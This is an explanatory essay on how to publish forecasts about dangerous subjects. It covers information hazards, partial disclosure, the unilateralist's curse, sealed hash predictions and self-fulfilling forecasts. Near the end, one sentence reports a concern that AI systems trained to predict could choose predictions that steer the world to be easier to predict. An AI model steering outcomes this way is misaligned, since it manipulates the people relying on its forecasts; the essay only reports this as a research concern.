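# Publishing Forecasts on Dangerous Subjects: What to Disclose, What to Withhold and How to Say It

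## What can be published about a forecast, and what can go wrong

A forecast is a stated probability, or range of probabilities, for a future event. Governments, scientists and private research groups forecast reactor accidents, asteroid impacts, epidemics, nuclear war, bioterrorism and the arrival of very capable artificial intelligence, usually to help people prepare. A town can evacuate, a ministry can buy vaccine, and a company can replace software before somebody breaks it. But publishing a forecast on a dangerous subject is risky, because somebody may use it to cause the damage it describes, react in a way that makes matters worse, or take it to mean something the forecaster never claimed. A forecaster who reaches an alarming result therefore has to choose how much of it to release, and to whom.

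The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" in *Information Hazards* (2011) for a risk of harm that arises from the spread of true information. Forecasters have written little about this problem. In *Good intentions, unintended consequences* (2024), Rostami-Tabar, Greene and colleagues found only one mention of harm in the popular forecasting textbooks they looked at, in a homework exercise in a book of more than 600 pages. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), a research agenda, leaves open which information hazards AI forecasts carry and how to guard or share the data behind them.

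A recent case from cryptography illustrates the choice between publishing and withholding. Elliptic curve cryptography protects most cryptocurrencies, and a large enough quantum computer could break it. Nobody has built one that large, but the fewer resources the attack needs, the sooner someone could build a capable machine. In 2025 Craig Gidney, who works on quantum computing at Google, found a way to cut those resources about tenfold. He had published such improvements before, because defenders need to know what an attack requires. This time, as he recalls in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026), people objected that if a working machine was only years away, some companies could not change their systems in time, and the details might help attackers more than defenders.

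*Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) describes the compromise, which was to publish the estimate but withhold the circuits, meaning the exact sequence of operations. Google announced in March 2026 that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits (the basic hardware units of a quantum computer) could break the 256-bit version in a few minutes. That was about a twentieth of the earlier requirement. In place of the circuits, Google supplied a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic construction that lets outsiders check a claim without seeing what makes it true. Within two months, André Schrottenloher, a researcher in France, had used the team's earlier papers to work out circuits that needed similar computing resources. Gidney now thinks that researchers should publish such results openly.

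### The layers of a forecast

Google could try this compromise because a forecast has several layers, and its makers can publish or withhold each one separately. The headline figure is the single number or date the forecast becomes known for. The full distribution gives a probability for every outcome or year, including the unlikely ones. The reasoning explains why the forecaster believes those numbers. The method covers the model, the code, the assumptions and the people whose judgement was used, and the raw data are the measurements or individual answers the forecaster worked from. Method disclosure means publishing both the method and the raw data. The pathway is separate from the method and describes the steps by which the harm would happen, such as the organism a bioterrorist would choose or the circuit a codebreaker would run.

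(Strictly, Google published an estimate of cost, not a probability. Gidney supplied a forecast of his own in his blog post: more than a 10% chance, but not more than 50%, that a code-breaking quantum computer could exist within years.)

The public can usually do without the pathway to harm, which is what an attacker mostly wants. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about human-caused epidemics. The median expert put the yearly risk of one that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI language models gained several stated abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The fivefold rise is alarming, but an attacker can't learn from those percentages which organism, supplier or technique to use. The numbers also remained open to revision. In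 *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates for a large outbreak in 2028 after seeing the results of a laboratory trial. The same separation applies to natural hazards. Astronomers published impact odds for the asteroid 2024 YR4 in early 2025, and nobody could use those odds to steer it.

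In the best-known exception, the headline figure itself had to be kept secret. In March 1940 the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls estimated how much uranium-235 a fission bomb would need, and they sent the result only through military channels, although Frisch had published the theory of fission in *Nature* a year earlier. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson retells the episode as a warning in *More on whether useful quantum computing is “imminent”*. He expects researchers to stop publishing estimates of what it takes to break real cryptosystems, for fear of informing adversaries, and adds that they may have stopped already. A reader replied under his post that anyone able to build a quantum computer that powerful could work out the estimate alone. That seems right about the builders, but it is less convincing about a government still deciding whether the machine is worth building,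 because such a government most needs to know what resources it would require. An estimate of what it would take to cause a disaster therefore deserves more caution than an estimate of the disaster's probability.

Publishing one layer can also reveal another. Gidney's circuits became known partly because his team had already published the main trick in a paper on another algorithm, though he doubts the secret would have lasted anyway. Announcing that a solution exists but won't be shared draws people to the problem. It also assures them that the problem can be solved, and finding that out is sometimes a large part of the work.

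Researchers routinely make partial releases without calling them that. *The tension between openness and prudence in AI research* (2019) points out that researchers often stop short of the most open option, since they promote some papers more than others and choose their audiences. In biology, *Biosecurity in an age of open science* recommends openness for most research and managed access for the small part that could aid misuse. One of the 21 forecasters whom Rostami-Tabar and colleagues interviewed wanted similar controls on who may use a forecast. In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic jointly announced that their unreleased AI models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but withheld the methods and the exact dates of discovery. They were reporting a discovery, but forecasters can also publish a conclusion while withholding the methods behind it.

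### Three harms of publication

The first harm people think of is misuse by attackers. Rostami-Tabar and colleagues give the example of a forecast of where a war will drive people from their homes. Aid agencies need it to place food and shelter, but a hostile army could use it to attack the places where displaced families will gather, and a more accurate forecast would help the army more. The example is hypothetical, though one interviewee had the same worry about "other war parties". The risk depends largely on how much detail is published. A national total would still help an agency raise money and would be of little use for targeting, whereas a map with dates would help both the agency and the army.

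People who mean no harm can also cause it by reacting to a forecast. Depositors who hear that a bank may fail can empty it. Households that expect a recession can cut their spending and bring it on sooner. Even a baseless forecast can damage something whose value depends partly on confidence. Babbush and Neven argue that unsubstantiated estimates about breaking a cryptocurrency's encryption can themselves be an attack on the currency. They therefore listed the parts of blockchain technology that quantum computers do not threaten.

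Rivals also react to forecasts, and a frightening number can motivate an attacker even if it offers no technical help. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* says that American worry about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start a biological weapons programme. It also says that when Western powers publicly renounced such weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan inferred that they thought the weapons useful and developed its own. Neither case involved a leaked technique. It is hard to know what either party would have done otherwise, but the cases limit how far one can argue that publishing a percentage is harmless.

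People can misread a forecast even when nobody is hostile or panicking. One forecaster in the interview study complained that people tend to take the single figure and ignore the range around it, and another said that a single figure makes a forecast look more certain than it is. One verb can also mislead readers. In *On reducing the cost of breaking RSA-2048 to 100,000 physical qubits*, Aaronson recalls telling a paper's authors to change their draft, because journalists would take a statement that something could be done to mean that the authors had done it.

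The distinction between these harms matters because a remedy for one can worsen the other. Hiding the method may slow an attacker, but it doesn't help a reader who has misunderstood the headline figure, and it removes the material a careful journalist would need to correct the mistake. Clearer wording helps that reader without helping or hindering the attacker.

### The harms of silence

Whether publishing a forecast does harm on balance depends on what would happen without it. Rostami-Tabar and colleagues frame this as a comparison between the likely harms of publishing and those of not publishing, of which there are also several.

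Withholding a forecast can leave people unwarned. Before the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, the spokesman for an official risk commission told residents that there was nothing to worry about. *But since the affairs of men rest still uncertain* (2012) lays much of the blame on the silence of the commission's scientists, who could have corrected the message at once. Warnings can matter even when the probability is quite low. Gidney thinks a code-breaking quantum computer within years is less likely than not, but still regards a chance above 10% as decisive for anyone whose job is security, since replacing hardware takes years. Secrecy can also do less obvious harm. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* notes that well-meaning people who do not know of a danger are more likely to cause an accident, and that those who must respond to an attack do it worse if others have withheld information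 from them.

Errors also last longer when forecasts are kept private. Most forecasting happens inside organisations, where outsiders cannot contest it. In a small example of the opposite, Google published the code for its zero-knowledge proof, and engineers at the security firm Trail of Bits found flaws in it, as they recount in *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026). Google fixed the flaws, and its scientific claims stood. To make such checking routine, Rostami-Tabar and colleagues propose a "model card" for each forecast, a standard sheet that lists the data, the model, the assumptions, the conditions under which the forecast applies and the name of somebody to contact if it looks wrong.

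Withholding a forecast can also damage trust. If the forecast later comes out, the public has a reason to discount the same office's later reassurances, even the true ones. The evidence for this is thinner. The L'Aquila paper observes that people do not greet routine tsunami, hurricane and flood warnings with cynicism, and it mentions Hawaii as a place where people understand the warnings and act on them. This is one author's impression, not a measurement, but it fits the idea that people learn to interpret warnings by receiving them.

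### What the numbers mean

A good deal of misreading comes from terms that sound alike. Suppose a forecaster publishes this distribution for some event:

| When the event happens | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 15% | 35% |
| 2029 | 10% | 45% |
| 2030 | 10% | 55% |
| Later or never | 45% | 100% |

The modal year is the year the forecaster thinks most likely. Here it is 2027, provided that no later year in the last 45% exceeds 20%. The median is the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. The running total is 45% at the end of 2029 and passes 50% during 2030, so the median falls in 2030. One newspaper can therefore report that the forecaster's most likely year is 2027, while another reports even odds by 2030. Both reports are accurate, although their dates are three years apart. Even the modal year is improbable, since the forecaster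 gives an 80% chance that the event will not happen in 2027.

A reporter who compares last year's mode with this year's median will report a three-year delay even if the forecaster hasn't changed any numbers. The AI Futures Project, which produced the AI 2027 scenario, complained of this kind of comparison in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, and conceded that it had not displayed its own medians prominently.

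A conditional forecast is a probability that holds only if a stated condition is met. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Such a condition is easily left out of a headline, though it can change the probability a lot. Suppose the table above also assumes that nobody intervenes, and the forecaster sees a one-in-four chance of an intervention that would delay the event until after 2030. The overall chance by the end of 2030 is then three quarters of 55%, or about 41%, and the median falls after 2030, beyond the end of the table. The 1.5% in the epidemic study is also conditional, and reporting it without the condition would overstate the experts' baseline fivefold.

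Forecasters who use a mathematical model often disagree with its output, because their overall judgement also allows for what the model leaves out. In April 2025 two versions of a model by Eli Lifland and others gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a "superhuman coder", an AI that outdoes the best programmers. Lifland's own median was 2030, because he put some weight on the model being flawed or missing important factors. By January 2026, according to the AI Futures Project, his forecast was about a year and a half later than a newer model's for automated coding, and about a year and a half earlier for AI that surpasses top experts in general. The phrase "the model's output" is also ambiguous, because running a model once with every uncertain input at its middle value sometimes gives a significantly different date from running it many times with randomly drawn inputs and taking the median result.

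A scenario is a detailed story of one possible future, and it need not be a prediction. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland agreed that many of the concrete details in his group's story were unlikely, even if its general course was reasonable. Both can be true because a story with ten independent details, each 80% likely, has only about an 11% chance of getting all ten right. The details make a scenario vivid, but they also make it a poor source for a median date.

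"Worst case" is the vaguest of these terms. The climate-science blog RealClimate (2019) asks which worst cases are plausible and how anyone could tell. It also asks whether scientists keep quiet about extremely unpleasant outcomes, or avoid the most alarming ones for fear of putting people off. One author may use the phrase for the worst outcome in twenty and another for the worst in a million. In the table above, a planner who dreads the event might call its arrival in 2027 the worst case, even though 2027 is also the most likely single year. A worst case is useful to readers only if its author gives its probability, or at least the cut-off used.

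## Arguments for withholding, and who should decide

Before withholding anything, a forecaster needs to know which part of the forecast could do harm. Bostrom's 2011 typology helps because it sorts information hazards partly by the form the dangerous information takes. Of his six forms, the three that best fit forecasts are data, ideas and attention.

A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genome of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. In a forecast, the hazard is in the raw data and the detailed parts of the pathway. For example, an estimate of next year's cyberattacks on hospitals might be based on a list of hospitals with unpatched software. This is the easiest hazard to deal with, since readers who want the probability seldom need the list.

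An idea hazard is a risk that comes from a general idea, even without the details. Bostrom's example is the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. In a forecast, such ideas are mostly in the reasoning, and redaction does not remove them well. If a forecaster explains that the risk of an attack has doubled because attackers no longer need a certain rare material, readers have learnt the important part without seeing any data.

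An attention hazard arises when somebody draws attention to a dangerous idea that is already public. There are many ways to do harm, so an attacker has to search for an effective one, and experts who point to the most promising shorten the search. Even a headline figure published without details can do this, and a ranking does it better. An attacker could start with a table of the attacks a government thinks most likely and most damaging. Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy*, written for the staff of an AI company, takes this worry far enough to treat the company's interest in certain techniques for training networks faster as confidential, even when the techniques are already in the literature. Some people similarly argue that publishing short AI timelines speeds up a race between developers.

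Taken strictly, the worry about attention would rule out almost any public discussion of risk. Bostrom allows that studying catastrophic risks might do more harm than good, but he hopes that on balance it reduces them. He also points out that secrecy can attract attention, citing Peter Wright's *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* warns that a late, public quarrel over whether to release something is especially bad, because it publicises the information and shows attackers which methods experts fear. A forecaster worried about drawing attention to a result should decide whether to publish it before announcing that it exists.

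Another of Bostrom's categories, "evocation hazard", is the risk that vivid wording sets off reactions that dry prose would not, which is a reason to take care with scenarios. A reliable forecast of how leaders would react in a crisis could also weaken nuclear deterrence, although no forecaster is likely to be that reliable soon. A state can threaten to take steps that raise the risk of war, and the threat works partly because nobody knows how a crisis would end.

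A forecast can fit one of these categories and still be worth publishing in full. Bostrom deliberately does not say how common or serious the hazards are, and he thinks the best response is often to ignore them. Someone has to judge each case and will sometimes be wrong.

### The unilateralist's curse

The chance of such a mistake grows with the number of people who could make it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) compares this to an auction, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated what the item is worth. When several groups hold the same information and any one of them can release it, the group that does so will be the one most optimistic about the consequences. In the paper's model, this happens even though everyone wants the common good and each group is as likely to be too cautious as too bold.

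Suppose five research groups have each arrived at the same dangerous estimate, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each group independently has a 20% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. The chance that all five withhold it is 0.8^5, or about 33%, so the chance that at least one publishes it is about 67%. With ten groups, that chance rises to 89%. For N groups with an error rate of p, it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. To keep the chance of publication at 20%, the same as for a single group, each of the five groups would have to cut its error rate to about 4.4%.

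The formula assumes the groups make their mistakes independently. If all five rely on one bad adviser, they will be wrong together, and the chance falls back towards 20%. The formula also assumes they hold the same information. If no other group has the forecaster's model, none of them can release its output, although any colleague with a copy could.

Bostrom and colleagues give several historical examples. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each kept it secret. Staff at the *Progressive* magazine then worked out the mechanism and published it, because they thought nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. It is still hard to say whether they were wrong. The case of Thomas Austin is clearer. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, but Austin did it in 1859, and the rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

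### Who should decide

The groups could remedy this by sharing their reasoning and reaching agreement, but they may not know of one another, and sharing the reasoning behind a dangerous forecast may itself release the information they are deciding whether to withhold.

Each group can instead raise its own threshold for publishing. A forecaster who wants to publish can suppose that everyone else who has the forecast has decided against it, and then ask whether the release still looks safe. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the threshold for a simple case, where the true value of a release and the error in each group's estimate of it both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A group on its own should release whenever its estimate is above zero, but the threshold rises to 0.54 with two groups and to 1 with four. The groups don't have to communicate, but each needs a rough idea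 of how many others there are.

The remaining remedies take the decision away from the individual group, though it can still disagree. The groups can appoint one reviewer, vote, or defer to an existing law or custom. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together. They held that discussion at the Asilomar conference in February 1975. Astronomers review a serious asteroid threat for up to 72 hours before announcing it.

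These rules give very different results. In the first two columns of figures below, each of five groups has a 20% chance of misjudging a forecast, whether it is harmful or useful. In the last column, the groups lean towards secrecy, and each has a 60% chance of mistaking a useful forecast for a harmful one.

| Rule | Harmful forecast gets out | Useful forecast stays hidden | Useful forecast stays hidden, with a lean towards secrecy |
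|---|---|---|---|
| Any group may release | 67% | under 0.1% | 8% |
| One group acts as reviewer | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Majority vote | 6% | 6% | 68% |
| Any group may veto | under 0.1% | 67% | 99% |

Voting on whether to release a forecast works very well as long as the voters are usually right. If they share a bias, voting makes matters worse, and a useful forecast is then much more likely to be published if any group can release it alone. A veto has the opposite flaw to unilateral release, because it lets the most pessimistic group decide for everyone.

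Bostrom and colleagues accept that deferring to the group would worsen any existing bias against acting alone. They also cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, though most of his colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. They concede that history may not favour their principle, since dissidents who defied their contemporaries often brought about progress, but reply that people may remember the dissidents' successes better than their failures. They add that scholars in past centuries were probably too deferential for other reasons, whereas modern science rewards originality, so the curse may matter more now. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* makes their concession about history central to its objection.

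Forecasters lean towards publishing or withholding depending on where they work. Academic groups compete to publish first, while officials may fear blame for a false alarm. A vote on whether to publish is therefore more useful among rival laboratories than among the departments of one ministry, which may all have the same reasons to withhold.

Who gets a vote also matters. Bostrom and colleagues note that a vote among those able to act leaves out the people the action would affect, as well as anyone who gave up the work because they thought it too dangerous. Residents near a reactor, for example, can't vote on whether to publish a forecast they aren't allowed to read, so a reviewer would have to represent them.

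### The case for openness

Other people can correct a published forecast more easily if they can see the data and method behind it. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise, but withheld its genetic sequence for fear that somebody would use it as a weapon. According to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, this also severely limited the number of groups able to work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received the organism, their results contradicted the original claims about both the sequence and the antitoxins. Until then, the alarming claim had been public without the material needed to check it. A forecaster who publishes a frightening probability but withholds the method also risks leaving an error uncorrected.

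Defenders often need the same details that would help an attacker, so secrecy can be the more dangerous choice when the threat does not depend on an attacker. In 2011 virologists announced that they had made H5N1 bird flu, which rarely spreads between people, contagious in a laboratory mammal. Publishing the mutations might have helped someone build a pandemic virus, but withholding them would have made it harder to spot the same changes in wild birds and so, as *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* points out, would have increased the risk of a natural pandemic.

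The value of secrecy depends on who the attackers are. A few sophisticated attackers, such as state laboratories, probably know or can soon discover whatever a forecaster found easily, so hiding it mainly handicaps defenders. Secrecy is more useful against many unsophisticated attackers, who may never reach even an obvious insight alone. One piece of a method is also less dangerous when several others are still missing, and the piece that is hardest to discover deserves the most protection. These considerations favour publishing most probabilities.

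Openness also makes forecasters and their employers accountable. Bostrom quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that people inside a secret system gain status from what they alone may know, and so come to see publication as a threat to national security. Kantrowitz thought that openness in peacetime would eventually make a country militarily stronger, even if its rivals stayed secretive. Whether or not he was right, an agency has a conflict of interest when it decides whether to release a forecast that would embarrass it. Bostrom adds that exceptions can weaken the general habit of honest reporting. He calls this danger a norm hazard, and it is a kind of information hazard that favours openness.

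### Criticism of the concept

Some critics think the phrase "information hazard", often shortened to "infohazard", does harm of its own. In *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes*, Beren (2023) reports that AI safety researchers who believed they had a dangerous idea avoided testing it and seldom searched the literature for it. When Beren later heard such ideas, some had been public for years, with mixed evidence that they worked. Calling an idea too dangerous to share also makes its owner look clever and responsible, and nobody can show that the claim is exaggerated. Leaders can use the same excuse to avoid explaining their decisions. *Why EA biosecurity epistemics are whack* similarly complains that worry about infohazards keeps people who work on pandemics within the effective altruism movement from acquiring and checking knowledge.

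This is testimony about a small community, and Beren accepts that some information is too dangerous to share, but the proposed standard is demanding. Before calling an AI technique an infohazard, a researcher should have strong evidence that it works at scale, that it advances the field substantially, that others do not know it and that it has no use for safety. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* instead treats uncertainty about a hazard as a reason for caution, because underestimating the danger usually does more harm than overestimating it.

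Each standard suits the field it comes from. Most ideas for training neural networks don't work, and releasing one usually does limited damage. A route to an epidemic could kill many people, and nobody should test it to find out whether the worry was justified. But a forecaster can still meet the easy part of Beren's standard by searching the literature before deciding a conclusion is too dangerous to publish.

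*Infohazard is a predominantly conflict theoretic concept* objects that the term mostly describes conflicts of interest. It distinguishes ordinary secrets, which one party keeps from another, from knowledge that would hurt everyone if everyone had it. A bank's private forecast of its own failure is at least partly an ordinary secret, while a recipe for a pandemic would endanger the bank and its rivals alike. Anyone who withholds a forecast as hazardous should therefore say who would be harmed, because a ministry that calls a forecast about its own reactors hazardous may mean that it is hazardous to the ministry.

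### Between full release and silence

Delaying publication of a forecast is worthwhile if somebody will use the time. In 2005 a journal briefly held back a paper on poisoning the American milk supply while officials raised objections. Software companies can often repair a flaw during an agreed delay, after which the details are much less useful to attackers. But replacing a country's encryption takes years, so a delay of a few weeks would achieve little. Delaying a flood forecast would leave people in danger.

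Sharing a forecast with only a few people can preserve much of the benefit of publishing it. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish, writing about biological risks, argue that telling one key researcher sometimes achieves almost everything publication would, while avoiding most of the danger. Choosing the recipients is difficult, however. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding software flaws, and kept it from everyone else. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) described this as close to what security researchers have long asked for, but noted how little the public had been given. Beren objects more generally that a small circle of trusted experts soon has too much to review and shuts out newcomers who might have had the best ideas. Recipients could also profit from some forecasts, for example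 by selling a bank's shares after learning early that it is likely to fail.

Another choice is to publish the total without the pathways. Anthropic did this with the flaws that Mythos Preview found. More than 99% of them had no fix yet, so the company described the scale of the problem and gave details of only a few. But outsiders who see only a total cannot check it for errors such as double counting. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) reports that three of the programme's published totals fell between October and November 2026, largely because the company found that many of the reported flaws were duplicates.

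### Sealed predictions

A forecaster can keep a forecast secret for now, and still prove later that it existed, by publishing only its cryptographic hash. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a text of any length. Changing one comma in the text produces a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the hash to the text. After the event, the forecaster releases the text, and anyone can repeat the calculation and check that the result matches the published hash.

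A short prediction can be guessed from its hash. If the text is only "the epidemic will begin in 2028", a reader can hash the same sentence for every year until one matches. *Is there a convenient way to make sealed predictions* gives the standard solution, which is to add a long random string to the text before hashing it, then release the text and the string together later. The discussion was prompted by people who thought their ideas about building advanced AI were too hazardous to publish.

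The hash function also has to be secure. Kelsey and Kohno (2006) described a "Nostradamus attack", in which a cheat publishes one hash and later produces a text that matches both the hash and the outcome. Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger (2007), in *Predicting the winner of the 2008 US Presidential Elections*, carried it out against MD5, a hash function then in wide use. Using a PlayStation 3 games console, they made twelve documents with the same hash, each naming a different winner, including Barack Obama and Paris Hilton. Modern functions such as SHA-256 have no known weakness of this kind.

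Even with a good hash function, readers can't tell how many other predictions the forecaster sealed. During the 2014 football World Cup final, a Twitter account appeared to have predicted the score, the scorer and the timing of the winning goal. StatsChat's *Multiple testing, evidence, and football* (2014) explained that none of these events was improbable on its own, and that anybody could post dozens of guesses and delete the wrong ones. Sports Illustrated's *The Twitter account saying FIFA fixed the World Cup is a fraud* (2014) reported that someone had saved an image of the account before the wrong guesses disappeared.

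Hashes make this trick easier, because readers can't tell what an unopened one contains. Someone who seals 20 unrelated predictions, each with a 10% chance of coming true, has an 88% chance of at least one success to show off (1 − 0.9^20, the same calculation as for the unilateralist's curse). Sealing one prediction for every possible year guarantees a success if the event happens in one of them. If the sealed text gives a probability, such as a 30% chance of an epidemic, a single outcome is very weak evidence of the forecaster's skill, and readers would need to see the whole set of predictions.

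The remedy is a public list from which nobody can remove a hash. George describes such a website in *Sealed predictions a solution*. Each entry shows a description of the subject and a fixed date on which the text will appear. Users cannot delete their claims, though George, who runs the site, could open them early. Anthropic keeps a similar ledger for software flaws. It publishes a hash first, then adds details in stages as it notifies the software's maintainers and the agreed delay runs out. Withdrawn entries stay on the list, but if Anthropic withdraws one before revealing it, readers see only its hash and date. Anthropic (2026) cautions that the listed dates come from its own records and can be earlier than the day a hash first appeared, so an outsider who wants proof of timing should save a copy of the page. No list can stop someone from sealing other predictions elsewhere under another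 name.

While a forecast is sealed, outsiders get no warning from it and cannot correct it. Sealing is more useful if the forecaster also sends the text privately to somebody who can act on it, such as a health ministry. Once the forecaster releases the text, the public can check exactly what the forecaster predicted and when, and can ask the ministry how it responded.

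## Forecasts that change the event they predict

People's reactions to a published forecast may change the outcome. A self-defeating forecast becomes false because people act on it. For example, if a traffic service predicts that a road will be quiet, drivers switch to it and fill it up. A self-fulfilling forecast becomes true because people act on it, as when a prediction that a sound bank will fail starts a run that makes it fail. The sociologist Robert Merton, who popularised the idea, had in mind a belief that starts out false and leads to behaviour that makes it true, as *Model-based and empirical analyses of stochastic fluctuations in economy and finance* (2024) recounts.

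The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought such reactions made economic forecasting impossible. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts his 1928 argument that any forecast with enough authority would change the economy it described, whereas forecasts of natural events did not have this problem. On most dangerous subjects, a forecast can change some outcomes but not others. Publishing the odds of an asteroid impact does not change those odds, but it can change the number of deaths by prompting people to leave the area. A forecaster can therefore avoid much of the difficulty by forecasting the hazard, such as the height of a flood, and leaving out the casualties.

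Where the danger does depend on behaviour, whether a forecast makes itself more or less accurate depends on how people respond to one another. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers avoiding a jam are hermits and tend to make a forecast of the jam wrong, while depositors in a bank run are trackers and tend to make a forecast of the run come true.

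### The results of 1954

In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), Grunberg and Modigliani asked whether someone forecasting prices could allow for the public's reaction to the forecast and still be right. Herbert Simon asked the same question that year about election polls, which can help the leader (a bandwagon effect) or the candidate who is behind (an underdog effect).

Let R(p) be the true probability of an event after the forecaster publishes the probability p. The published forecast is correct if p = R(p). Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon showed that at least one such p exists if the outcome stays within fixed limits, as a probability always does, and R is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the published figure never makes the true probability jump.

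Simon's argument can be shown on a square with the published probability along the bottom, the true probability up the side, and a diagonal line where the two are equal. The curve for R has to run from the left edge to the right edge. Unless the curve has a break, it must touch the diagonal, and the point where it touches is a forecast that stays true after it is published.

Suppose that an epidemic has a 30% chance of reaching a city if nobody publishes a forecast, and that publishing a probability p leads people to take precautions that lower the risk to 0.30 × (1 − 0.5p). If the forecaster publishes 30%, the true risk falls to 25.5%, so the forecast is too high. If the forecaster publishes 25.5% instead, people take slightly fewer precautions and the risk is 26.2%. The forecast stays accurate after publication only if p = 0.30 × (1 − 0.5p), which gives p = 0.30 / 1.15, or about 26%.

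To find that number, the forecaster has to know how strongly people will react, including how much they will believe the forecast. If they are sceptical and react half as much, the right figure is about 28%. The error is small here, but it grows with the strength of the reaction. Palacio-Vera points out that even when a correct public forecast exists, forecasters may never find out what it is.

An event can also have more than one forecast that would be accurate if published. Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing if depositors stay calm and a 98% chance if they panic, and a high enough published figure makes them panic. Then either 10% or 98% can be accurate. A forecaster rewarded only for accuracy should prefer to publish 98%, because the outcome is then more certain. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call influencing the outcome in this way steering, as opposed to learning what was going to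 happen anyway. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) raises the same concern about AI systems trained to predict, which would have an incentive to choose predictions that make the world easier to predict.

### When no single number is true

The theorem doesn't apply if people's reaction changes abruptly at some published figure. Suppose the authorities act only on a forecast of 20% or more, and their action cuts the risk from 30% to 5%. If the forecaster publishes 20% or more, they act and the risk is 5%. If the forecaster publishes a lower figure, they do nothing and the risk is 30%. No published figure can therefore match the risk that results from it.

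Such thresholds are common in emergency planning, where someone must decide whether to order an evacuation. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports that the 1954 results have survived several challenges to their mathematics. It also reports Henshel's 1995 argument that real reactions are rarely continuous enough for those results to apply. Jordan's *On the predictability of economic events* (1980) found that even otherwise well-behaved model economies may have no statistically correct public prediction unless the forecaster uses a very narrow class of data.

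*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* proves that accurate prediction is always possible, however predictions influence outcomes. This is compatible with the threshold example if accuracy means that forecasts match outcomes on average over many cases. A forecaster who faced the same situation repeatedly could publish, at random, 20% in four cases out of ten and 19.9% in the other six. The event would then happen in about 20% of cases (0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 30%), which matches the average published figure. But this method is unsuitable for a warning service, because the authorities would fail to act in six cases out of ten.

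Accuracy and protection also conflict when there is no sharp threshold for action. Suppose the chance of action rises steadily from zero at a published 15% to certainty at 25%. Because the reaction is now continuous, there is again one forecast that stays true once published, at about 19.3%. Publishing it leaves the city with a 19.3% risk, whereas publishing 30% would cut the risk to 5% and so make the forecast false.

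The forecaster can publish both probabilities, as in "30% without action, 5% with action". This pair is true whatever the authorities do, and they can see from it how much their action would achieve. They need to apply their threshold to the first number or, better, compare the 25-point difference with the cost of acting. *Save 2050* (2026), a proposal for a worldwide prediction platform, likewise recommends phrasing forecasts as "if no action is taken, then ...", partly because people who think failure is certain may give up.

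Adding an overall probability can bring the problem back. If the forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that the authorities will act, the overall risk is 10%. An official who sees only that figure may conclude that action is unnecessary, but without action the risk is 30%. A forecaster who publishes the overall figure should therefore put the two conditional forecasts first and state exactly what counts as action.

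### Scoring warnings that worked

Suppose a forecaster publishes that pair of forecasts on 20 occasions and the authorities act every time. About one of the 20 events should happen. A critic who remembers only the 30% will have expected six and will call the forecaster an alarmist. The fair test is to compare the record with the 5%, since that was the forecast if the authorities acted.

The record doesn't test the 30%. To check it, a scorer needs evidence from comparable places where nobody acted, or from something the action could not affect, such as the height of the flood water behind a new barrier. Otherwise any false alarm can pass for a warning that worked. The forecaster can limit this excuse by publishing both numbers beforehand, along with what counts as action. The American projection of Ebola cases in 2014 was hard to check for the same reason, because it assumed no further intervention.

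Ordinary scoring rules can also reward exaggeration. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. When the forecast has no effect on the event, an honest probability gets the best expected score. In the epidemic example above, the forecast that stays true (26.1%) has an expected score of 0.1928, but a forecast of 28.8% does slightly better, at 0.1918. The higher figure prompts more precautions, which makes the epidemic rarer and easier to predict. A commenter on *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* explains the general result by noting that the forecaster gains both from being accurate and from making the outcome more predictable.

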